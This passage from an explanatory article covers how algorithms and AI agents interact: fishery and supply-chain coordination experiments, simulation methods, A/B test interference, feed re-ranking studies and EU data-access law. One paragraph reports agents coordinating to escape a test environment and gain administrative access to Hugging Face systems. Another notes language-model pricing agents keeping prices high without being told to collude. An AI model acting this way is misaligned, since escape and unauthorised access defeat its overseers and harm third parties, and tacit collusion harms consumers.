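| Fish stock after the early collapse | 29 | 701 |
| Total catch | 3,454 | 4,480 |
| Total profit | $25,324 | $44,100 |

Both groups first reduced the stock from about 2,500 fish to under 200. Agents with the protocol then cut back at about the same time, but those without it cut back at different times, and a single company that sent more boats could stop the recovery.

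The difference is large, but Chopra promotes the protocol and reports only one outcome for each version. The agents using the protocol also received extra information. In an example from the article, an agent says that it could fish conservatively "if others also coordinate", and agents might get some of the same benefit from saying this in an ordinary message. The protocol did less well in the technical paper, *Ripple Effect Protocol* (2025), where, with 12 agents over eight seasons, it delayed the collapse of the fish stock but did not prevent it.

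Chopra also tested agents that buy from and sell to each other in the Beer Game, a simulated supply chain. A retailer, a distributor, a supplier and a factory each see only their own stock and the orders from their immediate customer. Each orders a little extra to be safe, and the next company mistakes the extra for real demand. In Chopra's example, a 10% rise in customer demand becomes a 200% jump in factory orders, which requires each of the four companies to amplify the change only about 2.1 times. The protocol reduced total costs from $7,300 to $4,251. Chopra estimates that a central controller with full information could reach $2,619.

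Better coordination doesn't always benefit outsiders. An offer to hold back if others do too can save a fish stock, but sellers could use the same kind of offer to keep prices high. In the pricing experiments, language-model agents kept prices high even without a tool for making such offers.

### Agents outside the laboratory

There is much less evidence about language-model agents in real use. De Marzo and colleagues cite studies that found patterns typical of human social networks on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Large groups of agents can also do useful work. Minegishi and colleagues cite OpenAI's report that about 10,000 agents working in parallel produced a computer-checked proof about the equations of fluid flow, though other mathematicians had not yet reviewed it. One success doesn't show how much the number of agents contributed to the result.

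Agents can also coordinate in ways that nobody authorised. Minegishi and colleagues cite a 2026 report by OpenAI on an internal cybersecurity test. According to the report, agents in the test coordinated with one another as they escaped their test environment and gained administrative access to the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

None of this shows that the collective biases and tipping points found in the laboratory games also occur on real platforms. Agents there usually have different instructions from one another, see only some of each other's messages and have reasons to prefer one option. These differences could weaken conformity, although it could be stronger among agents that share instructions or run on the same popular model.

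Wikipedia has had longer to develop rules for automated accounts. On the English edition, a bot's owner must get approval for each specific task and respond to complaints, and any administrator can block a bot that malfunctions. People can use these rules to stop a fight between bots quickly once someone notices it, but slow fights are easy to miss. For example, Mathbot wrote certain links in a long form, and FrescoBot shortened them every month or two. According to Geiger and Halfaker, the two bots exchanged 41 reverts between April 2010 and October 2012 before someone raised the problem and Mathbot's owner fixed it.

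## Simulating many algorithms and people

Many researchers who study recommenders, navigation apps and trading programs use simulation because records of what an algorithm did don't show what would have happened without it. Wikipedia's edit history has this limit too, even though it shows everything the site's bots did.

Pappalardo, Ferragina and colleagues (2024), in *A survey on the impact of AI-based recommenders on human behaviours*, sorted 144 articles by two questions. Did the data come from real users or from a model? And did the researchers compare groups that got different recommendations, or study everyone under one system? The answers give four kinds of study:

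| | Observational (one system for everyone) | Controlled (different systems for different groups) |
|---|---|---|
| Empirical | Bots pose as users and log what YouTube recommends | 7,851 people use a video site like YouTube, with either balanced or slanted recommendations |
| Simulation | Each generation of a language model trains on text from the last | Simulated drivers cross Milan, and the share who follow a navigation app varies |

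Empirical studies record what people did, but companies own most of the data, and each city or platform has only one history. A simulation can show what might have happened otherwise. Between 2010 and 2016, as ride-hailing apps spread, weekday vehicle-hours of delay in San Francisco rose by 62%. In a simulation by Erhardt and colleagues without ride-hailing, they rose by 22%. We need the second figure to tell how much of the delay the apps caused, and nobody could have measured it on the street.

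Simulations can also cover adoption shares that no city has reached. In the Milan study, by Cornacchia and colleagues, carbon dioxide emissions were lower than without the apps when about half of drivers followed the suggested routes, but higher when few or nearly all did. Measuring emissions at a single adoption share would not have shown this pattern.

Pappalardo and colleagues found no controlled simulations of social media. Such simulations would require an open digital twin (a detailed working copy) of a real platform. None exists, so researchers test recommenders in more abstract models.

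### The procedure, step by step

Suppose researchers want to know what happens when taxi drivers adopt an app that predicts where passengers will be. They would proceed roughly as follows:

1. Choose the actors and write their rules, such as where drivers wait and when passengers appear.
2. Fit the rules to data, for example by adjusting how far drivers cruise until simulated waiting times match real ones.
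3. Give some of the drivers the app.
4. Let the app retrain on the simulated trips, including the ones it caused.
5. Vary the share of drivers who have the app, and the mix of competing apps.
6. Repeat every setting with different random seeds, the numbers that start the computer's sequence of random choices.
7. Compare the results with runs that have no feedback loop.

Cheng and Nguyen simulated 2,000 taxis. Average revenue fell as more taxis got tools meant to make them more efficient, probably because the equipped drivers competed for the same passengers.

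The repeated runs matter because a feedback loop can amplify chance differences. In the earlier example of two equally good songs, a single run may leave song A with 93% of the plays, which makes A look better than B. Over 100 runs, each song wins about half the time, so A's average share is about 50% and the recommender seems to have no effect. Only the spread of the results shows that one song dominates by the end of nearly every run.

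In the last step, a run with "no feedback loop" can have either no recommender or one that never retrains. Suppose a measure of concentration is 0.5 without a recommender, 0.6 with one that never retrains and 0.7 with one that does. The retraining recommender then adds 0.2, half of it from retraining. The run without a recommender also shows any drift that the simulation produces by itself, as in the retail and music simulation, where individual diversity fell at every adoption share.

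### Four designs

The main designs differ in what they hold fixed, which also determines how they can mislead:

| Design | What it holds fixed | Where it breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Equation model | Everything except a few quantities | Real actors differ from one another and change their behaviour |
| Agent-based simulation | The rules each actor follows | The rules may be guesses, and there are too many settings to test |
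| Replay of real data with simulated responses | The recorded people, items and times | People might have acted differently under another system |
| Language models standing in for people | The model and its instructions | The answers may differ from people's, or change with the wording |

Researchers can often solve an equation model exactly. Pedreschi and colleagues note that Ensign and colleagues modelled predictive policing with an urn. In a simple model of this type, each ball stands for a district. Every day, a ball is drawn at random and officers go to its district. The ball then goes back in the urn, along with another for the same district if the officers discover a crime.

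Suppose districts A and B start with 10 balls each, and officers discover a crime on 20% of visits to A and 10% of visits to B. Leaving chance aside, A's count grows by the square of the factor by which B's grows. When B's count has grown tenfold, to 100, A's has grown a hundredfold, to 1,000, so officers visit A ten times as often although it has only twice the crime. The equations also show that the gap never stops growing, which no finite number of simulation runs could prove. But they leave out any effect of the patrols on crime.

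An agent-based simulation follows each actor separately, so it can show who loses as well as what happens on average. In a simulation of ride-hailing by Bokányi and Hannák, always sending the nearest car made drivers' earnings more unequal, while favouring the lowest-earning drivers reduced the inequality.

Simulations this detailed take a lot of computation to check. Ten settings with three possible values each give 59,049 combinations, and running each combination with 30 seeds would take almost 1.8 million runs. *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) also reports that researchers could almost never replicate such models, and that some published findings turned out to come from software bugs.

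Replaying recorded data keeps more of the real world. Pappalardo and colleagues describe a study in which Bouchaud used data from volunteers to simulate Twitter timelines that ranked posts by predicted engagement. These timelines showed less varied political views. However, the politicians had already written their tweets, so replay can't show how they would change their writing to suit the ranking.

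Replay has a similar weakness in finance. A trading program that runs on last year's prices can buy any amount without moving them. Market simulators such as ABIDES avoid this by having many trading programs send orders to a simulated exchange, where a new program's orders change the prices the others receive. The related ABIDES-Gym lets learning algorithms train in such a market. The results still depend on how strongly the simulated traders react.

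### Algometrics and adoption-sensitivity curves

A model that predicts better than another on past data can predict worse once people act on its forecasts. Schmitt (2026) proves this in *Algometrics* by separating two kinds of error. Historical risk is a model's average error when it only forecasts, while deployment risk, or performative risk, is its average error when its forecasts also lead to trades.

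Suppose a signal *h* predicts tomorrow's return. Without any trading on the signal, the return is *h* plus random noise with a variance of 0.25. One model forecasts the full amount, *f*(*h*) = *h*, and a cautious model forecasts only a quarter of it, *f*(*h*) = 0.25*h*. When traders act on a forecast, they push the price against the signal, so the return becomes

$$y = h - 1.35\,\alpha f(h) + \text{noise}$$

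where *α* is the adoption share. If the signal has a variance of 1, a model that forecasts *c* times the signal has an average squared error of

$$\big(c(1 + 1.35\alpha) - 1\big)^2 + 0.25$$

The table gives this error for both models. Each one faces the market that its own users create.

| Adoption share | Error of *f*(*h*) = *h* | Error of *f*(*h*) = 0.25*h* |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.81 |
| 0.2 | 0.32 | 0.72 |
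| 0.44 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| 0.6 | 0.91 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 2.07 | 0.42 |

The first model is clearly better on past data, but the cautious model is better once the adoption share exceeds about 0.44. At a share of 0.6, the first model forecasts a return of 1 when the signal is 1, but its users' trades reduce the average return to 0.19. The cautious model forecasts more accurately as adoption rises because the trades bring the return closer to its low forecast.

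Retraining would not necessarily repair the first model. At full adoption, the best forecast is about 0.43 times the signal *h*. But a model that forecasts *h* produces returns of −0.35*h*, so a model retrained on those returns forecasts −0.35*h*, and the next one forecasts 1.47*h*. Each retraining multiplies the gap between the model's forecast and the best forecast by −1.35*α*, where *α* is the adoption share, so the swings grow when *α* is above about 0.74.

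Schmitt recommends that tests of financial models include an adoption-sensitivity curve, which plots performance against adoption share. The table shows the same relationship in numbers. Drawing the curve requires an estimate of how strongly trades move the price, here 1.35. Researchers can't get this estimate from past data if nobody was trading on the forecasts, because the records would look the same whether the true number was 1.35 or 0. They can get it by deliberately varying the trades, for instance by randomising small orders.

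Until they do, they should draw curves for several values of the coefficient. If it were 2.7, the cautious model would be better at adoption shares of about 0.22 or more, but if it were 0.6, the first model would be at least as good at every share.

The example isn't a model of any real market, and it covers only one step of feedback. But Schmitt cites evidence that published trading signals lose predictive power once they become widely known, and he points to August 2007, when many funds with similar strategies failed together. If a model's users trade too little to move prices, an ordinary test on past data may be enough. This depends on how much money follows the model, not on how complicated it is, so even a very simple model can need a curve.

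### Why matching the totals is not enough

Researchers validate a simulation by checking that it represents the real world accurately enough for its purpose. Most start by comparing its totals with known ones, but different rules can produce the same totals.

Suppose song A gets 60% of the plays on a real platform. In one simulation, listeners ignore recommendations and choose A 60% of the time because they like it more. In another, they like both songs equally, but half of their plays come from a recommender that picks A 70% of the time. That also gives A 60%, since 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.6. If the platform switched the recommender off, A's share would stay at 60% in the first simulation and fall to 50% in the second. Both simulations match the observed share, so researchers can't use that share alone to tell how much the recommender affects what people play.

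Thomas Schelling's segregation model, an agent-based model from the early 1970s, led to a dispute of this kind. Its simulated households move to avoid being heavily outnumbered by another group, and their moves segregate the city. Larooij and Törnberg note that the model leaves out explanations such as structural racism and redlining, in which lenders refuse to serve certain districts. Household preferences or these other causes could produce a similar map, but banning redlining would help only if redlining contributed to the segregation.

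*From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* (2025) describes one remedy, pattern-oriented modelling, which requires a simulation to reproduce several patterns at different levels at once. In the song example, researchers could look at the plays that came from searches. If A also gets 60% of those, the first simulation is right, and if it gets 50%, the second is.

Fitting more settings is of limited use, since a simulation with enough of them can match nearly any data. A bad fit is also hard to interpret, because the fault may lie in the settings or in the structure of the simulation. *Model Capacity Frontier* (2026) proposes finding how well each structure can fit the data across all its permitted settings before changing the structure.

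The human response is often the weakest part of a simulation. The hospital simulation of 130,000 admissions had to assume how often doctors act on a warning. In the song example from the section on recommenders, a simulation would show a runaway effect if it assumed that 60% of picks came from recommendations and no such effect if it assumed 40%, without measuring anything about listeners. *Ex Machina* got different results from the same investment game by changing only the type of simulated investor.

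Researchers can deal with this by varying the assumed response and reporting where the conclusion reverses. They can then check whether real people's response is above or below that point, which is usually easier than measuring the response exactly.

### Language models as stand-ins for people

Researchers can use a language model to simulate people without writing rules for their behaviour. They describe a person in words and ask the model what that person would do. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (Anthis, Liu and colleagues, 2025) argues for this approach. It cites a test on 70 experiments with representative US samples, in which GPT-4 predicted 91% of the variation in average effects after an adjustment for measurement error. In another study, researchers interviewed 1,052 people and gave each transcript to a model. The model predicted a person's survey answers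 85% as well as the person's own answers from two weeks earlier did. For example, if people repeat 80% of their answers, the model would get about 68% right.

These results are impressive for individuals, but the people in these tests were not reacting to each other. *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling* (2026) warns that researchers often confuse testing the agents with testing the whole simulation. A small individual error can become large in a feedback loop. For example, if simulated people respond an eighth too strongly, a loop gain that should be 0.8 becomes 0.9, and the total effect of a disturbance doubles.

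Some evidence suggests that language models respond too strongly to one another. Early votes on a Reddit post influence later ones, and in a simulation by Yang and colleagues, this herding was stronger among language-model agents than among people. Larooij and Törnberg report the result in the published version of their review, *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation*.

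Simulated people may also be too much alike. In the 11–20 game, each of two players asks for between 11 and 20 points and receives them, plus 20 more if the request is exactly one below the other player's. People chose widely different numbers, with a median of 17, but language models almost always chose 19 or 20. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) calls this uniformity the "average persona" problem. It matters for studying interaction because people who differ react differently, while identical drivers would all leave a crowded road at the same moment.

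Anthis and colleagues accept that lack of variety, bias towards particular groups and excessive agreeableness are problems. They think richer descriptions can help, and the interview transcripts did reduce differences in accuracy between demographic groups. For now, they recommend cautious use in pilot studies. The *Boundary* paper also treats such simulations mainly as a source of patterns and hypotheses, so the two papers agree more than their titles suggest. They disagree more about how soon better methods could justify stronger claims.

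How the instructions are written can also change a simulation's results. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, had two copies of a model play ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma. In each round, both players earn 3 points if they cooperate and 1 if they defect. If only one defects, it earns 5 and the other earns nothing. The instructions described the player as strategic and eager to maximise its payoff, either in a paragraph or in a bulleted list. Over 30 runs of each version, GPT-5.2's cooperation rate was 76 percentage points lower with the list than with the paragraph.

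The gap was about 77 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 36 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and only 1 for DeepSeek-V3.2. Testing DeepSeek alone would have suggested that the format doesn't matter. DeepSeek's consistency across formats doesn't make it a good stand-in for people, since a model that always made the same choice would be just as consistent. Other changes, such as how the instructions displayed the history of play, mattered much less.

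Some changes to a simulation should affect its result. In a second experiment, 100 simulated social media users posted and replied in a network. When like-minded users started with slightly more connections to each other, the share of interactions within the same camp rose from 46% to 54%. Ye and colleagues treat this as a limit on where a claim about echo chambers holds. A result that depends on bullet points, however, reflects the software rather than society.

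Ye and colleagues accept the objection that all simulations, and experiments with people, are sensitive to their design, but they reply that other fields have developed standard checks for this. The cause of the sensitivity is also harder to find with language models. A programmer can read the rule that makes an ordinary simulated driver change roads, but nobody can look up a similar rule to explain why a bulleted list makes a language model defect.

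Comparing simulations with human data would settle much of the dispute, but researchers still do this inconsistently. Larooij and Törnberg examined 35 simulations with interacting language-model agents. Fifteen relied entirely on subjective judgements, such as whether the behaviour seemed believable, and another seven relied mainly on them. Some researchers used a language model to judge the output of language models. About half of the studies included some objective comparison with outside evidence. The review's search ended in March 2025, and newer work such as *Towards Simulating Social Media Users with LLMs* (2026) compares models with what real users did.

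Reproducing a famous human experiment proves little if the model was trained on text about it, as Barrie and Törnberg objected in the case of the naming game. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) describes a two-stage test in which researchers first reproduce known findings and then make new predictions. The second stage is more convincing if someone then checks the predictions with people. The paper also limits the language models to strategic choices, such as where to invest, while fixed rules run the market.

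Simulations with language models are more credible when the models represent software than when they represent people. Neves and Bussmann, in *Smart Agent-Based Modelling with LLMs*, simulated two firms that let language models set their prices, in a market where the competitive price is 6 and the cartel price is 8. The models settled above the competitive price without instructions to collude. They don't need to resemble human managers for this result to be relevant, because a firm could deploy the same models. But the results changed between English and Portuguese, so testing a single set of instructions isn't enough even here.

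### What to demand of a simulation

Ye and colleagues propose that stronger claims need stronger checks. A study that only suggests an idea can do with fewer than one that explains a cause, and advice to a regulator needs the most. Anyone who plans to act on a simulation should look for at least the following:

- **The missing world.** The study says what it compares the algorithm with, and includes runs without the algorithm and without retraining.
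- **The spread over many runs.** An average can hide the fact that every run ended at one extreme or the other.
- **A curve over adoption shares.** If several suppliers compete, the study also varies the mix of models.
- **The assumed human response.** The study gives the source of the assumption and how far it can change before the conclusion reverses.
- **A test on facts that the researchers did not use for fitting.** The best test is whether the simulation predicts the effect of a change that really happened, such as a new ranking rule.
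- **For language models, several wordings and several model families.** If the models stand in for people, the study also compares the behaviour of the whole group with that of a human group.
- **The code and the full instructions.** Other researchers need both to find software bugs and to test wordings that the original study left out.

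## Measuring interactions in live systems

A simulation can run the same market twice, with and without an algorithm. Companies with a live system usually approximate this with a randomised test, or A/B test. They give the algorithm to a randomly chosen treatment group, withhold it from a control group and compare the results. The comparison is unreliable if one participant's treatment affects another's outcome, which statisticians call interference.

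Suppose an online marketplace has 1,000 sellers who each sell 100 items a month. It gives 10% of them an algorithm that improves their product descriptions, and their sales rise by 5%, to 105 each. Customers don't buy more in total, so the 500 extra sales all come from the other 900 sellers, who drop to an average of 99.4. In this test, sellers with the algorithm sell 5.6% more than sellers without it. But when the marketplace gives the algorithm to everyone, each seller sells 100 items again.

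A bigger test would not reveal this. If the algorithm always gives a seller 5.6% more sales than a seller without it, monthly sales per seller are:

| Sellers with the algorithm | Sales with it | Sales without it | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 100 | – |
| 10% | 105.0 | 99.4 | 5.6% |
| 50% | 102.7 | 97.3 | 5.6% |
| 90% | 100.5 | 95.2 | 5.6% |
| All | 100 | – | – |

The 5.6% figure is correct for a single seller deciding whether to use the algorithm, but not for the marketplace as a whole, because its total sales never change.

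The marketplace could discover this by giving the algorithm to 10% of sellers in some cities and 50% in others. Sellers without the algorithm would average 99.4 in the 10% cities and 97.3 in the 50% cities. The comparison works only if customers mostly buy from sellers in their own city. Pappalardo and colleagues argue that in complex social systems, researchers can never fully isolate a control group from the choices of the treatment group.

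### Recommenders that learn from each other's users

Interference can also occur between people who don't compete for anything, if the algorithms in a test share training data. *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms* (Brennan, Lin and colleagues, 2023) calls the resulting error symbiosis bias. For example, a new recommender might show its users recently published items more often. Their clicks go into a shared log, and the old recommender learns from it which of these items are good without having to try them out.

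Suppose the old recommender gets 10 clicks per 100 recommendations. The new one loses 1 click by showing untested items, but if everyone used it, the information it collected would add 4, for a total of 13. In an ordinary test with half the users on each, both recommenders gain 2 clicks from the shared log. The old one gets 12 and the new one 11, so the company rejects a recommender that would have raised clicks by 30%. As *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (2025) points out, companies also use such tests to decide what to develop, so they may abandon a whole line of work.

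Brennan and colleagues compare three repairs. A data-diverted test trains each recommender only on its own users' clicks. A cluster-randomised test assigns whole groups of similar users, such as countries, to one recommender. A co-diverted test splits the items as well as the users, so that each recommender has its own half of the catalogue. Based on a simplified version of their model, the first two would give these results in the example:

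| Design | Clicks with the old recommender | Clicks with the new one | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone on the same recommender | 10 | 13 | +3, the true effect |
| Ordinary test, shared log | 12 | 11 | −1 |
| Separate logs, half the users each | 10 | 11 | +1 |
| Whole regions, with 20% of useful data from other regions | 10.4 | 12.6 | +2.2 |

Using separate logs correctly identifies the better recommender but shows only a third of the effect, because the new recommender learns from only half the users. With 10% of users, it would get 9.4 clicks and again look worse than the old one. A company can compare two equally small groups and leave everyone else out of the analysis, but then both recommenders have little data. Splitting the catalogue creates another problem, because having fewer items to choose from reduces some recommenders' performance more than others'.

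Brennan and colleagues also simulated 100 users and 1,000 items. The ordinary test was biased in most comparisons, and in the worst cases it overstated almost tenfold how often users accepted a recommender's suggestions. All three repairs reduced the bias. In the main setting, splitting both users and items worked best and using clusters worked worst, though the invented example might suggest the opposite. The ranking depends on how little the clusters overlap, so a company can't assume that a ranking from someone else's simulation applies to its own system.

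Brennan and colleagues' field evidence comes from a large commercial recommender that boosted new content in some countries. In the control countries, engagement with new content was higher where users' interests overlapped more with those in treated countries. Among the treated countries, overlap made almost no difference, so the influence seems to have run mostly from treated to control countries. Brennan and colleagues acknowledge that this before-and-after analysis isn't fully rigorous. Countries with similar tastes might have engaged with the same new content anyway.

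A good test should keep the feedback loops that will exist after launch. If the new recommender will retrain on its own users' clicks, that loop is part of its effect. Only the loop between the two recommenders is a source of error, because it will disappear when the company picks one of them.

### Regions, switching and staggered adoption

Randomising whole regions also works for prices, routes and deliveries. In the marketplace example, regions with the algorithm would sell no more than regions without it, which is the correct result. But the results are less precise, because a company with two million users in 40 regions has only 40 units to compare. A strike or a local holiday in one region can noticeably change the result.

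A switchback test avoids the need for many regions by switching an entire market back and forth between two algorithms. Everyone in the market has the same algorithm at any given time, so there is no separate control group for the new algorithm to affect. However, the algorithm used in one period affects conditions at the start of the next. If a ride-hailing company changes its dispatch program every hour, the new program starts with cars wherever the old one left them. Longer periods reduce this problem but leave fewer periods to compare.

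Switchbacks, like any short trial, can also miss most of the effect of a slow feedback loop. Brennan and colleagues add that companies may find switchbacks unacceptable because they briefly expose a large share of users to an experimental algorithm.

When researchers can't randomise who gets an algorithm, they can use the fact that places adopt it at different times. They compare the change in places that have just adopted it with the change over the same period in places that haven't. The study of German petrol stations by Assad and colleagues relied on staggered adoption of this kind. The comparison supports a causal claim if both sets of places would have changed in the same way without the algorithm. That assumption fails if stations buy pricing software because they expect margins to rise.

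Feedback loops make the choice of comparison group especially important. Suppose pricing software raises margins by 1 cent a litre at first and by 3 cents after a year, as the programs adjust to each other. Town A adopted it a year ago and town B adopts it now. From just after A's adoption to just after B's, the margin rose by 2 cents in A and by 1 cent in B. An analyst who uses A as the comparison would conclude that the software lowers margins by 1 cent, although it raised them in both towns. Towns that have never used the software are a safer comparison, but there may be few left once a product is popular.

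### Bots that help people coordinate

In a laboratory, researchers can randomise whole groups and observe all the interaction inside them. *Locally noisy autonomous agents improve global human coordination in network experiments* (Shirado and Christakis, 2017) did this with 4,000 people in 230 groups. Each group formed a network of 20 positions. Every player chose one of three colours and could change it at any time. The group had five minutes to ensure that no two neighbours had the same colour. Players saw only their own neighbours' colours, and everyone earned more if the group finished sooner.

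Groups often got stuck. Each player had already chosen the colour least common among their neighbours, so nobody could improve matters alone, but a clash remained. To resolve it, someone had to choose a colour that looked wrong given their neighbours' colours.

In most of the groups, bots took three of the positions. They normally picked the colour that minimised clashes with their neighbours, but in some groups they picked at random 10% or 30% of the time. Shirado and Christakis also varied whether the bots had many neighbours, few neighbours or random positions. One of the nine combinations clearly helped:

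| | People only | Bots in central positions, 10% random |
|---|---|---|
| Groups that solved the task | 20 of 30 (67%) | 17 of 20 (85%) |
| Median time to solve it | 232.4 seconds | 103.1 seconds |

Bots with no randomness reduced the number of clashes but made the unsolvable ones last longer. Bots that were 30% random shortened the unsolvable clashes but created more clashes overall. Bots that were 10% random reduced the number of clashes and shortened the unsolvable ones, even between people with no bot as a neighbour. An ordinary test that randomised individual players would have counted those people as untreated and so underestimated the benefit.

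The best combination's result had a *p*-value of 0.015. Testing nine combinations gives roughly a 13% chance of at least one result that strong even if no bots helped. But a joint test also found differences between the conditions, and the bots worked about as well in another experiment with 340 people who knew they were playing with bots. So the finding seems reasonably solid for this game, although a five-minute puzzle with 20 players is much simpler than a road network or a market.

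Bots can also help by changing who interacts with whom. *Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups* (Shirado and Christakis, 2020) reports an experiment in which 1,024 people in 64 networks played a game where each could benefit others at a loss to themselves. Cooperation usually declines in such games, but it rose from 60.4% to 79.4% when bots intervened in people's choice of partners.

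### Re-ranking real social-media feeds

Experiments on real platforms are harder to arrange. CSMaP's *Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media* (2025), a commentary from a New York University research centre, notes that they generally need the platform's cooperation, which is rare. Researchers can now run them without the platform's help by using a browser extension that changes a volunteer's feed before it appears on the screen.

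*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) describes a study that used this method on X and that *Science* published in 2025. A language model scored political posts for eight signs of partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes, such as support for political violence. For a week, the extension moved posts with at least four of these signs down the feeds of some of the 1,256 participants and added such posts to the feeds of others.

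Participants who saw fewer of these posts rated the opposing party 2.1 degrees warmer than their control group did, on a scale from 0 to 100. Those who saw more rated it 2.5 degrees colder. The first estimate is uncertain, with a confidence interval from 0.15 to 4.06, but chance is a less likely explanation because opposite changes to the feed moved people in opposite directions. While scrolling, participants who saw fewer of these posts also reported less anger and sadness, and those who saw more reported more, but these differences did not appear in the survey afterwards.

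Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, ran a larger and longer experiment, with 9,386 people over six months around the 2024 US election. A browser extension changed participants' feeds on Facebook, Reddit and X at the same time. Two of the five ranking methods promoted constructive posts, and one of these also demoted hostile ones. Two others replaced political posts, one with posts that challenged stereotypes of the parties and the other with posts likely to appeal to both sides. The fifth added news from a range of reliable sources.

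Across all five methods, the gap between people's feelings toward their own party and the other party shrank by about 1.5 degrees. Part of this came from cooler feelings toward their own party. Time spent fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 on X. Participants reported slightly worse experiences, and the study found no effect on well-being, news knowledge or support for partisan violence. The effect on polarisation is small (0.027 standard deviations), but a platform could apply a new ranking to everyone and keep it in place.

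Interference barely biases these experiments, because a few thousand volunteers are too few to change what millions of others post. For the same reason, the experiments can't measure what would happen if a platform changed everyone's feed. Stray and colleagues acknowledge this limit and expect the full effect to be larger, because less polarised users would share less polarising posts and creators would adapt to the new ranking.

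If the loop gain were 0.3, meaning each round of influence returned 0.3 of the change, the 1.5 degrees would grow to about 2.1. But creators might learn to write divisive posts that the classifier rates as constructive. If that made the gain −0.3, the effect would shrink to about 1.2 degrees. We can't tell from the experiment which gain is right.

### Audits, donated data and reconstructed events

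In an audit with test accounts, researchers create accounts that differ in one respect and record what the platform shows each one. If two new accounts are identical except that one watches dieting videos to the end, a consistent difference in their recommendations must come from that behaviour. The audit can support causal claims about the recommender but not about people, because a test account has no opinions to change. According to *Why Better Platform Data Won't Show Regulators What They Need to See* (Stravato Emes, 2026), small choices such as session length can lead audits to different conclusions, and findings may be out of date within months.

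In data donation, real users request their own records from a platform and give them to researchers. These records can show what people saw and how it varied between groups. They don't show that recommendations caused what people did next, because the platform chose those recommendations partly by predicting that behaviour. Volunteers may also differ from other users. Stravato Emes reports that TikTok's records contain links to videos but not the videos themselves, so researchers lose the content when a link expires.

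Investigators can reconstruct a single failure from time-stamped logs, as regulators did for the Flash Crash. The logs can rule out explanations in which the supposed cause came after the effect. If investigators also have the programs' code, they can replay the events with one step changed to test whether that step caused the failure. The replay is less reliable if the change would have made other programs or people react differently. Comparing logs from several companies also requires synchronised clocks. If two firms' clocks differ by 10 milliseconds and their programs react within 1 millisecond, nobody can tell from the logs which program acted first.

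Incident databases, which collect reports of failures, can establish that a kind of failure happens and suggest how, but they rarely show how often or why. Suppose a database lists 20 price spirals, and in 15 of them both sellers used the same software supplier. If three-quarters of all competing pairs of sellers share a supplier, 15 is the number expected by chance, so the pattern would not be evidence that sharing a supplier contributes to price spirals.

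These databases also miss most near-failures. If the seller profnath had noticed the price of the fly book at $100, the loop gain between the two programs would have been the same, but nobody would have written about it. Leaving out near-failures also hides what prevents harm. If price caps stop 45 of 50 spirals, the database lists only the other five and has no evidence that caps work. Companies could fill this gap by recording every time a cap, a circuit breaker or a person stops a program, and how long the program ran without trouble. Even serious events can go unrecorded, as some probably did during the San Francisco blackout.

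### What researchers can demand under EU law

The EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers a legal right to some of the data that these methods lack. Its strictest rules apply to platforms and search engines that at least 45 million people in the EU use each month. About 25 had that status by September 2026 (Bruns, 2026, *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*). The European Commission added Reddit, Roblox and ChatGPT in August, with ChatGPT classed as a search engine (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*).

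*What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* (Marsh and Seiling, 2026) explains the two ways researchers can get platform data under Article 40 of the Act. Since 2023, Article 40(12) has let eligible independent researchers ask a platform directly for public data, such as posts, in a form that a program can collect. Article 40(4), fully in force since October 2025, lets researchers who meet further conditions apply through a national regulator for data that isn't public. Under both routes, the research must concern systemic risks in the EU.

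The first route has worked badly at X. In December 2025, the Commission fined the company €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers. *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data* (Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering, 2026) reports that the Commission found X had accepted only 4.7% of their requests. In February 2026, a Berlin court ordered X to give one organisation free access until the end of June so it could study the Hungarian election.

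In July, the Commission accepted X's promise of free access, faster decisions and terms that let eligible researchers collect public data automatically. Samuel (2026), in *X's Data Access Remedies Are a Win for Researchers*, doubts that this will last. He notes that, according to a public tracker of applications, X had not granted any researcher direct access.

The second route could provide the records of recommendations that outside researchers need, but it has barely started. Most of the largest platforms have their EU base in Ireland, so the Irish regulator handles most requests. According to *Article 40(4) Of The Digital Services Act*, a guide from the first half of 2026 by the law firm Matheson, the regulator had not yet ordered any platform to provide data and had reportedly rejected one application. A platform can ask for changes to a request, go to mediation or appeal.

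Platform data may be incomplete even for researchers with approved access. Stravato Emes cites studies finding that the platforms' research tools omit about half of what users see on Instagram's Explore page and a quarter of the videos in TikTok's main feed. She also argues that even complete platform data would show what a system did but not how it affected people.

### Interactions between companies

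Article 40 is less useful for studying how different companies' systems affect each other. A researcher would need data from each company and would often have to match the same person's records across them, which raises privacy problems. The law also doesn't cover petrol stations, hospitals or robotaxi fleets.

Large platforms must also publish yearly risk assessments and outside audits. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) describes a searchable library that makes these documents easier to compare. But each company assesses only its own services, so a feedback loop between two companies could easily be missing from both reports.

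Regulators can more easily collect data from several companies at once. Britain's High Court ruled that TikTok, X and Meta must give the regulator Ofcom large amounts of data on activity and moderation, according to LBC's *Social media giants must provide 'vast' amounts of data to Ofcom*. These data are mostly totals, but to detect a loop between two recommenders, a regulator would also need to know when each company changed its system and how the same users then behaved on both platforms.

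Researchers outside the platforms can measure some of these interactions by collecting data from users. Stray and colleagues' browser extension logged 196 million items that participants saw on three platforms. But it changed all three feeds at the same time, so the results can't show whether people spent more time on X because they liked its new feed or because they liked Facebook's less.

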